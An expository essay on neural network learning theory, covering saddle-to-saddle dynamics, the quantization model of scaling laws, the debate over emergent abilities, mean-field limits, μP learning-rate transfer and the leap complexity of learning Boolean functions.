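*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers an explanation for why a network with hundreds of neurons can behave for a while like a network with one. The explanation covers fully connected layers, convolutional layers and attention. Adding a ReLU neuron with zero weights to a small network at its best solution leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero, so the small network's solution is also a resting point of the larger one. It is usually a saddle, because the new neuron could reduce the loss if it grew.

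The paths between saddles also have a simple structure. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training and act as one neuron. If training stays near such a path, the network adds one effective unit at each stage. In a linear network, each new unit raises the rank of the weights. In a ReLU network, it adds a kink to the function, and in an attention layer it adds a head, a unit that selects which tokens to draw information from. If the zigzag network for parity learned this way, it would acquire its corners one by one. Zhang and colleagues show a small ReLU network following this pattern in simulation, but analyse the dynamics in detail only for two-layer linear and quadratic models.

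The two models learn in stages for different reasons. In linear networks, all the neurons grow together along the strongest mode in the data. In the quadratic case, which includes simplified attention without the softmax, a single unit gets ahead of the others. Its growth resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, at $t = 99$, the second has only reached 0.04. Under ordinary exponential growth, the first would still be 25 per cent ahead.

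This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding neurons hardly changes the plateaus of a linear network, but adding heads shortens the plateaus of linear attention, because the largest starting values are then closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau of the linear network except the first, but only shortens those of linear attention. The theory also predicts that staging should fail when the initial weights are large and random, because they start too far from the simple paths. Two-layer tanh networks begin by aligning their neurons, but aligned tanh neurons can't keep acting as one neuron, so the network probably won't visit the later saddles.

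Depth mostly affects how long training stays near the first saddle. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the time to leave this saddle when $r$ layers start with small weights of scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at normal size. The time doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, but it grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$ and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\geq 3$. Making the small weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed delay when two layers start small, but multiplies the time by 10 when three do and by 100 when four do.

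Rawal and DeWeese also found that learning does not happen in stages if the network has a single output. Several features of the target then leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the data fix in advance. The correlation table of such a network has one row and so only one mode, which all the features share. The escape time is inversely proportional to the size of the correlation between target and inputs. For parity that correlation is zero, and the theory excludes it.

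ReLU is not smooth, so deep ReLU networks need a separate analysis. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) showed that in the best direction for leaving the origin, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16. This is a fairly mild preference for simple solutions, and the result covers only the first escape.

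### Smooth curves from many separate skills

Many small, sudden steps can add up to a curve that looks smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power law as the models get larger.

They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. In the basic version each input needs one skill, and the $k$-th most common skill is the one needed with probability

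$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss on an input is $b$ if the network lacks the skill and $c$ if it has it. Networks learn the most common skills first. After $n$ skills, the average loss is $c$ plus an extra $b-c$ on every input that needs a skill beyond the $n$-th. Replacing the sum over those skills with an integral gives

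$$L_n = c + (b-c)\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\approx\; c + \frac{b-c}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the constant $\zeta(2)$ is about 1.645, and the exact sums are:

| Skills learned, $n$ | Inputs that need a missing skill | Inputs that need skill number $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.0061% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.000061% |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the remaining excess loss by about 1 per cent, too little to notice on a curve. But on the one input in 16,000 that needs this skill, the loss falls from $b$ to $c$. So a safety researcher worried about a rare, dangerous skill would learn almost nothing from the average loss.

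To relate loss to resources, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the number of parameters $N$. They also assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Rare skills then need much more data, so excess loss falls only as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with the number of examples $D$. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters or four times as many examples.

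They tested the model on 500 versions of sparse parity at once. Each input had 100 random bits and a label saying which version to solve. Each version depended on three of the bits, and the versions' frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on any one version stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different versions, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. Networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency. This is strong evidence that discrete steps *can* produce a smooth scaling curve, although the experimenters built the skills and their frequencies into the data.

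The evidence from language models is much weaker. On Pythia, a family of openly released models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. If the model is right, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills, and the skill frequencies should fall with a slope of $-1.08$ on a log-log plot. Michaud and colleagues tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens by the gradients they produced in the smallest Pythia model, and the sizes of the groups gave a slope of about $-1.24$. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement fits any $\alpha$ between about 0.04 and 0.44 and hardly tests the theory.

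Most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of at one. The model can explain this if those tokens need several skills, but a process with no discrete skills would explain it too. The paper calls the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably its riskiest. A power law in the average loss doesn't settle whether skills are discrete, because continuous learning can also produce one. In the linear network, for example, modes of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on appear at times roughly proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the total squared error falls roughly as $1/t$, even though each $a$ passes through every value between zero and its final strength.

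Few later studies have tested the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so loss falls faster during training than predicted. The paper also proposes a "domino" model, in which the network starts learning some skills only when it has finished learning others. The domino model predicts equal exponents for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published results. If skills depend on each other, frequency alone would not decide the order in which they are learned, a limitation of the quantization model that Michaud and colleagues had already listed.

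### Is the jump in the network or in the score?

Researchers call an ability of language models emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it appears abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the abruptness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and that an answer counts only if all its tokens are right. An answer of $m$ tokens then scores $q^m$:

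| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer | 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

If per-token accuracy $q$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 as models grow, the ten-token score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. On a test with 200 questions, a model with $q=0.5$ would most likely get none right and appear to have no ability. When the three researchers scored addition by correct digits instead of correct sums, larger models improved gradually, according to a 2024 article in Quanta Magazine.

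A single multiple-choice question can have the same effect. The logits of two options can approach each other smoothly for months of training while the score stays at 0, and the score changes only when they cross.

The main reply comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curves. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval) and a set of maths word problems in two languages.

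To check whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability the model gave the correct option also stayed flat until about 2.2. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model had learned more of the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly.

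I would separate two claims here, which the word "emergent" runs together.

The abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues names sharpness and unpredictability as two properties of emergent abilities. In these results, the scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the improvement is not sharp. But they are flat above that loss, so nobody could have extrapolated the later improvement from the earlier scores. The reply therefore gives strong support for unpredictability but does little to support sharpness. Its continuous measures also covered only the exam questions and not the maths problems, where long answers make a scoring effect most likely.

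Other evidence for real jumps comes from following one network through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. In the sparse parity experiment, the loss on each version is also continuous and still stays flat before it drops, so scoring can't explain the drops.

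In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a set of checks instead of a general verdict: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. This seems the right approach, because whether a jump comes from the scoring or the network may vary by task.

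### Forecasting the loss, the order and the date

In a linear network, the equations predict the total loss, the order in which the modes appear and when each one appears. The order is the most robust prediction, because modes that start at the same small size $a_0$ appear from strongest to weakest. The times also depend on $a_0$. When $a_0$ is cut from 0.001 to 0.0001, a strength-1 mode reaches half its final size at $4.6\tau$ instead of $3.5\tau$. In linear attention, which head grows first depends on the random starting weights.

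For language models, total loss is the easiest to forecast, because a developer can fit a power law to the losses of small models and extend it to larger ones without knowing what any of them learned. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts these well-established laws with the less conclusive research on specific capabilities. Using the quantization model, a developer could predict the order in which a model learns skills by estimating how often each skill would help to predict the training text. But the developer must name each skill in advance, and the method fails if the skill depends on others.

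Predicting when a model will learn a skill is harder still. With $\alpha=1$, the time to learn a skill grows as the square of its rank, so mistaking the 200th skill for the 100th makes the forecast too early by a factor of four. The exponent for training steps is also the one the model predicts incorrectly. A threshold like the one Du and colleagues found is more useful in practice, because once one model has crossed it, a developer can estimate when another model with the same data, tokenisation and architecture will cross it. This doesn't work for an ability that no model has yet shown, because its threshold is unknown.

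## The mean-field limit: a layer as a distribution of neurons

A few equations can describe staged learning in a linear network because each mode evolves independently. A nonlinear network with thousands of neurons can rarely be separated this way. The mean-field limit describes a layer as a distribution, which gives the share of neurons with each setting of the weights. A single equation then describes how this distribution changes during training.

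### The transport equation

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$, and $\theta_i = (a_i, w_i)$ stands for both. The output is an average over neurons, which becomes an integral over a probability distribution $\rho$ as $N$ grows:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\;\longrightarrow\;\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

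Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) derives an equation for how this distribution changes during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach published the same limit that year, as did Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden.

The derivation starts from the squared loss. Write $g(x;\theta) = a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for one neuron's output and $y$ for the correct answer. Multiplying out the square gives

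$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[y^2] + \frac{2}{N}\sum_i V(\theta_i) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

with $V(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x;\theta)]$ and $U(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}[g(x;\theta)\,g(x;\theta')]$. $V$ is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the correct answer. $U$ is high for two neurons whose outputs agree, so it discourages duplicates. Each neuron moves downhill on the sum of the two, and the distribution obeys

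$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla_\theta\Psi\big),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

up to a constant that sets the unit of time. The left side is the rate at which the density of neurons with weights $\theta$ changes. On the right, $-\nabla\Psi$ is the velocity of a neuron with those weights, and $\rho$ times that velocity is the current of neurons passing through. The divergence, $\nabla\cdot$, compares how many neurons enter a small region with how many leave it.

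Substituting the definitions of $V$ and $U$ gives a simpler reading of $\Psi$:

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho) = -\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,g(x;\theta)\big].$$

Every neuron therefore moves so that its output correlates better with whatever the whole network still gets wrong.

The loss is convex in $\rho$, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the best solution, as it usually would. Neurons move continuously and can't jump, and Mei and colleagues compare them to particles in a gas. If the distribution splits into two separate clumps, each clump keeps its share of the neurons for as long as they stay apart, even if a different split would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach proved that training still converges to a global minimum under certain conditions.

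Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to separate two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. All directions are equivalent here, so only the lengths of the weight vectors matter, and the equation reduces to one dimension. Its solution closely matched the histogram of lengths in the real network. In a harder version, only 60 of 320 directions carried information, and the equation reproduced the long plateaus in the loss. With an unusual activation function, training reached a low loss from one spread of initial weights but a high loss from another, and the equation predicted both runs. These are good results on the prediction test, at a width far below the 10,000 that Imbue's summary gives.

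### Lazy and rich training

The factor $1/N$ in front of the sum affects how far each weight moves in a training step. Suppose the factor were $N^{-s}$, with outgoing weights of ordinary size. The gradient for an incoming weight is then proportional to $N^{-s}$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight by about $\eta N^{-s}$. The output adds up $N$ such changes and multiplies them by $N^{-s}$ again, so it moves by about $\eta N^{1-2s}$. For the output to change by a normal amount at every width, $\eta$ must be about $N^{2s-1}$, and each weight then moves by about $N^{s-1}$.

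| | Output scaled by $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Output scaled by $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to $N$ |
| Movement of one incoming weight | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | constant |
| The same for $N=10{,}000$ | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Output before training | ordinary size | about $1/\sqrt{N}$ |

With the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$, thousands of tiny coordinated movements add up to a large change in the output, but no single neuron changes noticeably. Researchers call this the lazy regime. With its features frozen, the network behaves like a linear model, and all that matters about those features is the neural tangent kernel,

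$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. With the factor $1/N$, the neurons have to move substantially to produce any output at all. This is the rich regime, and the mean-field equation describes it.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every way of scaling a deep network's initial weights and learning rates by powers of its width. If the scaling is stable and the output changes at all during training, the infinite-width network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, never both. The proof covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU. They also computed the limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words from text. With the tangent kernel, the vectors for American cities and states stayed essentially random, while in the feature-learning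 networks the two groups separated more clearly as width increased.

Scaling up a network's output can make it lazy even if it isn't wide. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which 200 ReLU neurons are trained to match a target network of three neurons. When the experimenters multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the neurons hardly moved, so anyone looking for a learned mechanism in that network would find mostly its random starting weights.

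### Each neuron and its background

The mean-field equation is circular because the neurons together determine the remaining error, and that error determines how each neuron moves. In a wide network, removing one neuron barely changes the error, so each neuron in effect responds to an error it does not influence. A solution is self-consistent if neurons that move in response to a given error together produce that same error.

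Mei and colleagues give an exact version for training with weight decay and random noise in each update. The distribution then settles at

$$\rho_*(\theta)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\,\Psi_\lambda(\theta;\rho_*)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less noise and $\Psi_\lambda$ is $\Psi$ plus the penalty for large weights. The unknown $\rho_*$ appears on both sides, and under their conditions there is exactly one solution.

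In 2026 Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan demonstrated self-consistency experimentally. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a task with two-dimensional inputs, so that each neuron's incoming weights were a point in the plane. The trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network as a background and separately trained 2,048 single neurons, each from its own random start, to predict the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Together, these neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had a very similar loss to the original's. When the background was wrong, the distribution of new neurons didn't match it.

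One commenter was surprised that neurons trained only on the leftover error could add up to the whole function. The formula for $\Psi$ explains this, because neurons in the original network also respond only to the current error, so a new neuron moves through the same landscape as they do. Some error must remain for this to work, since a perfect fit would give the new neuron no training signal. The experiment is also an easy case, with unlimited data and a weight space so small that 2,048 points fill it densely.

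Vaintrob and Greenspan want interpretability researchers to use such limits. They argue that anyone who claims to understand a mechanism in a real network is comparing it with an idealised model that people already understand, so the field needs a collection of these models. Their main example is modular addition, where Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's Bayesian analysis of infinitely wide networks produced the trigonometric algorithm that researchers had already found by reverse-engineering trained networks. They say the theory would have supplied that algorithm "for free" if nobody had found it first. That would be a success on the mechanism test, although researchers already knew the answer.

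Another commenter asked whether the method works for narrow networks that rely on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The reply was that a network may need far fewer neurons than the high dimension of its neuron distribution suggests, because the output on a random input is a single number and averages of single numbers converge quickly. In one simple model of superposition, the features also behave like separate theories that interfere with one another. But the usual mean-field setting no longer applies at small width, and the modified version is so far a heuristic. This is a serious limitation if language models pack many features into each layer.

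### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a neuron in a middle layer has $N$ incoming weights, so we can no longer represent the layer's neurons as points in a space of fixed dimension. Dynamical mean-field theory instead describes each neuron by its input $h$ on every training example at every moment of training.

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) develops this theory by averaging over the random initial weights. Before training, a neuron's input is a sum of many independent random terms, so it follows a bell curve. What survives the averaging is mainly a table of correlations,

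$$\Phi(x,x';t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\phi\big(h_i(x,t)\big)\,\phi\big(h_i(x',s)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The table records how similarly the layer represents example $x$ at time $t$ and example $x'$ at time $s$. A second table does the same for the gradients that travel backwards through the network, and a further term links the two because the same random weights carry both.

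The solution must again be self-consistent. A theorist can guess the tables, simulate many independent neurons that respond to them, compute new tables from those neurons, and repeat until the tables stop changing. With 100 examples and 1,000 training steps, one table has ten billion entries, so this is practical only for small problems. The tables show which inputs a layer treats alike, which often helps in finding a mechanism, but not which neurons are responsible.

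Yang and Hu reached a similar description using a different technique, Tensor Programs. At each point in training, the neurons in a wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. Yang and Hu's limit keeps the separate steps of gradient descent, so infinite width doesn't require gradient flow.

### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The maximal update parameterisation, μP, extends the rich scaling to deep networks. For example, in a hidden layer trained with Adam, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. The initial weights are random and have size about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so their $N$ contributions to a neuron's input partly cancel and add up to about 1. The weight changes follow a gradient that depends on the layer's inputs, so their contributions reinforce one another and add up to about $N\eta$. The learning rate must therefore be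 proportional to $1/N$ to keep this total the same at every width. If 0.004 is the best learning rate at width 256, the rule gives 0.000125 at width 8,192.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the method. In ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. The researchers then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proved that in deep linear networks the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under μP, but not under the standard or neural tangent scaling.

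Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list further signs that companies use μP or something close to it, including Llama 4's internal MetaP technique and Grok-2's configuration files.

But the same paper found that the theory explains only the beginning of training. μP assumes that changes to the weights reinforce one another about $\sqrt{N}$ times as strongly as the weights themselves do. When Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the LLaMA architecture, this ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width they tested. From then on, μP's smaller learning rates would make a wide network learn too slowly.

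Weight decay keeps this from happening. Under AdamW, a weight matrix settles at a size where each step changes it by a fraction proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Learning rates transfer well when engineers multiply $\lambda$ by the factor by which μP divides $\eta$. This keeps both $\eta\lambda$ and the fractional change constant, which cancels the scaling that μP prescribes. Kosson and colleagues got most of μP's benefit just by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start. They trace the failed assumption to batches that are large relative to the network's width, which can't happen when width goes to infinity first. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes that μP mainly helps early in training and needs adjusted weight decay to help for longer.

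The limit led to a method that saves a lot of compute, but it explains little of why the method works over a full training run.

### How far a finite network strays

If $N$ neurons are drawn at random from $\rho$, the resulting network has an average squared error of about $1/N$ relative to the infinite network, so its output on a typical input is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 neurons, this error is about 0.01, and halving it takes four times as many neurons.

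Even with an average squared error of 0.0001, the output could be off by 0.5 on one input in 2,500, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1 after rounding.

Training can make the approximation error grow, because neurons that start slightly away from their mean-field paths change the prediction error that all the others respond to. Mathematicians study this as propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that the neurons are nearly independent. Mei and colleagues bound the approximation error by about $\sqrt{D/N}$, where $D$ is the number of weights per neuron, times a factor that grows exponentially with training time. If the squared error grew like $e^t$, keeping it at its initial level until $t=10$ would take 22,000 times as many neurons, and until $t=20$ almost 500 million times as many. For a task with a long plateau, the guarantee would require an impractical number of neurons.

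Real errors seem to be much smaller. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, compared networks of different widths with a much wider one containing the same starting neurons. One of their tasks was sparse parity with four relevant bits out of 32. The squared difference in output fell at least as fast as $1/N$ from a width of 4,096 upwards, and it mostly shrank during training. They looked for a task on which the approximation fails and didn't find one. They tested parity at only one input size, so the experiment doesn't show how the required width grows with the number of bits. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* also found a width error close to $1/\sqrt{N}$ throughout training.

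The proofs are improving slowly. Glasgow and colleagues replaced the exponential factor with a polynomial one, but their result requires, among other conditions, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. They don't expect a polynomial number of neurons to be enough if a fixed share of them comes extremely close to a saddle, where tiny differences determine when each one leaves.

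Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, gave a bound that holds for all time and needs no such curvature. It requires the integral of $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ over all of training to be finite, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the infinite network above the lowest achievable value. If $\mathcal{L}$ falls like $t^{-c}$, then $c$ must be greater than 2. The squared error then shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/3}$, and like $1/N$ once $c$ reaches 6. However, the bound grows exponentially with the integral, and a long plateau makes the integral large, so sparse parity may again be learned too slowly for the bound to help. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still describes convergence under more realistic assumptions as largely open.

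### What the distribution leaves out

The distribution doesn't identify individual neurons. This is often harmless, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If the theory predicts that a tenth of the neurons detect some feature, an experimenter can look for neurons with the right weights. But an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour from a trained network needs to know exactly which neurons to change, and can't get this from the equation.

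A few decisive neurons are harder to handle in the mean-field limit. Three neurons out of 10,000 make up 0.03 per cent of the distribution. Ignoring them is justified if their outgoing weights are of ordinary size, but if those weights are around 3,000, the three neurons together shift the output by about 0.9 whenever each has an activation of 1. Removing them would barely change the histogram of neurons, and if they respond only to a rare input, it would barely change the average loss either.

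Conversely, the infinite network can rely on neurons too rare to appear in a network of realistic width. Glasgow and colleagues describe networks that learn a target depending on one hidden direction in $d$ dimensions, with weights that can grow without limit. A few neurons in the infinite network start unusually close to that direction, and the network can learn by amplifying them. For a fourth-degree target with $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, about one neuron in 50 trillion starts this close. With these neurons, the infinite network learns in about 32 units of time, while a network of realistic width needs about 1,000. The limit therefore mispredicts both how fast the realistic network learns and how it does so. Keeping every neuron's weights at a fixed length prevents this shortcut.

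Differences between training runs also disappear in the limit. Yang and Hu proved that with feature learning the infinite-width output is deterministic, so two runs on the same data in the same order compute the same function even if their random seeds differ. If the data and the starting distribution are rotationally symmetric, the mean-field solution stays so throughout training, although no finite set of neurons can be. A developer who wants to know how often training ends in an unusual solution has to train the network many times, because the limit gives only one outcome.

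## Which Boolean functions the mean-field equations say can be learned

The mean-field limit predicts that a wide two-layer network can learn some Boolean functions of a few hidden input bits from a number of examples proportional to the input length. It predicts that other such functions, including sparse parity, cannot be learned from that many examples at any learning rate. Ordinary networks do learn sparse parity, however.

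### The merged-staircase property

Writing a bit as $-1$ if it is 1 and as $+1$ if it is 0 turns sparse parity into a single product. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is $-1$ exactly when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Every other function of bits is a weighted sum of such products. The logical AND of two bits, for instance, is $\frac{1}{2}(1+x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)$, which equals $-1$ only when both bits are 1.

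Now compare two targets that depend on three of $n$ bits:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,\qquad h_2 = x_1x_2x_3.$$

A network in the lazy regime, or any other method with fixed features, needs on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either $h_1$ or $h_2$. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, showed that a network whose features change during training can learn $h_1$ from about $n$ examples, but can't learn $h_2$ from that many. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each one contains at most one variable that hasn't appeared before. $h_1$ has the property, and so do AND and $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$. $h_2$ lacks it because its only product brings in three new variables at once, and $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ lacks it because $x_3x_4$ brings in two.

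The reason lies in how training starts. A neuron's initial weights have size about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so as $n$ goes to infinity the weights on the three relevant bits start at exactly zero. Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero, the weight $w_i$ of a neuron with outgoing weight $a$ obeys

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = a\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\big].$$

(This leaves out the irrelevant bits, which together act like Gaussian noise and don't change the argument.)

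For $h_1$, when all the weights are zero, $\sigma'$ is constant and the average $\mathbb{E}[h_1x_i]$ is the coefficient of $x_i$ in the target. That coefficient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ and $x_3$, so only $w_1$ moves at first, in proportion to $t$. Once $w_1$ is nonzero, $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ contains a term proportional to $w_1x_1$. Multiplied by $x_2$, this term matches the product $x_1x_2$ in the target. The rate for $w_2$ is therefore proportional to $w_1$, so its size grows like $t^2$. The rate for $w_3$ is proportional to $w_1w_2$, so its size grows like $t^4$.

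For $h_2$, $w_1$ changes at a rate proportional to $w_2w_3$, $w_2$ at a rate proportional to $w_1w_3$, and $w_3$ at a rate proportional to $w_1w_2$. All three weights start at zero, so they never move. The network stays at a saddle, and its output doesn't depend on the relevant bits. For $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the network learns $x_1$ and then stops, because $w_2$ and $w_3$ can each move only once the other is nonzero.

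### What the theorems cover

The results apply to two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling, trained on each random example once. The number of relevant bits stays fixed as $n$ grows, and the number of examples grows in proportion to $n$. In this setting, Abbe and colleagues proved that a function must have the merged-staircase property to be learned. Without it, the error stays above some positive level, whatever the learning-rate schedule or amount of weight decay.

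The property is only nearly sufficient, because symmetry can still block learning. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$ has the property, but swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves it unchanged. In the limit, every neuron therefore keeps $w_1=w_2$ and $w_3=w_4$, so the network gives $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient, although only $x_1x_3$ is in the target. Random coefficients produce such a case with probability zero. The general proof uses an unrealistic activation function, a polynomial of degree $2^{8k}$ for $k$ relevant bits, which is about 17 million for $k=3$. For plain staircases like $h_1$, any sufficiently smooth activation works if its first few derivatives at zero are nonzero. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) has since defined a broader class, hierarchical staircase functions, that includes these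 staircases.

The theory's error bound contains a factor exponential in the seventh power of training time, but actual agreement is much better than the bound guarantees. In a simulation with 100 input bits and 100 neurons, the limiting equation followed the test error on a four-term staircase until convergence.

The loss on a staircase may be predictable without modelling individual neurons. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced the network with a model that has none and reduced its training to equations for a few numbers. With Gaussian inputs, these equations correctly predicted how many times the loss of real networks dropped, and roughly when. In one of these runs, the real neurons specialised, which the equations can't represent, but the loss prediction was still good. The equations become less accurate on targets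 where specialisation matters more.

### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the theory to functions that miss the staircase condition. Put a function's products in the best possible order and find the largest number of new variables that any one product brings in. This number is the function's leap. They conjecture that a network trained on one fresh example per step needs about $n^{\max(\ell-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a function of leap $\ell$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and all constants gives:

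| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $n^5$ | 10 billion |

The parity of two bits fails the staircase condition by at most a logarithmic factor. The last two rows show how much an intermediate term can help. Once the network has found the first three variables, it has to find only three more.

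The conjecture has been proved only for some sums of nested products with Gaussian inputs, and only for a modified training procedure that fits the two layers one after the other and limits the size of the weights. In experiments with ordinary training, a network with 300 neurons learned a target function of 100 bits whose successive terms introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. It learned the terms in that order, in roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps.

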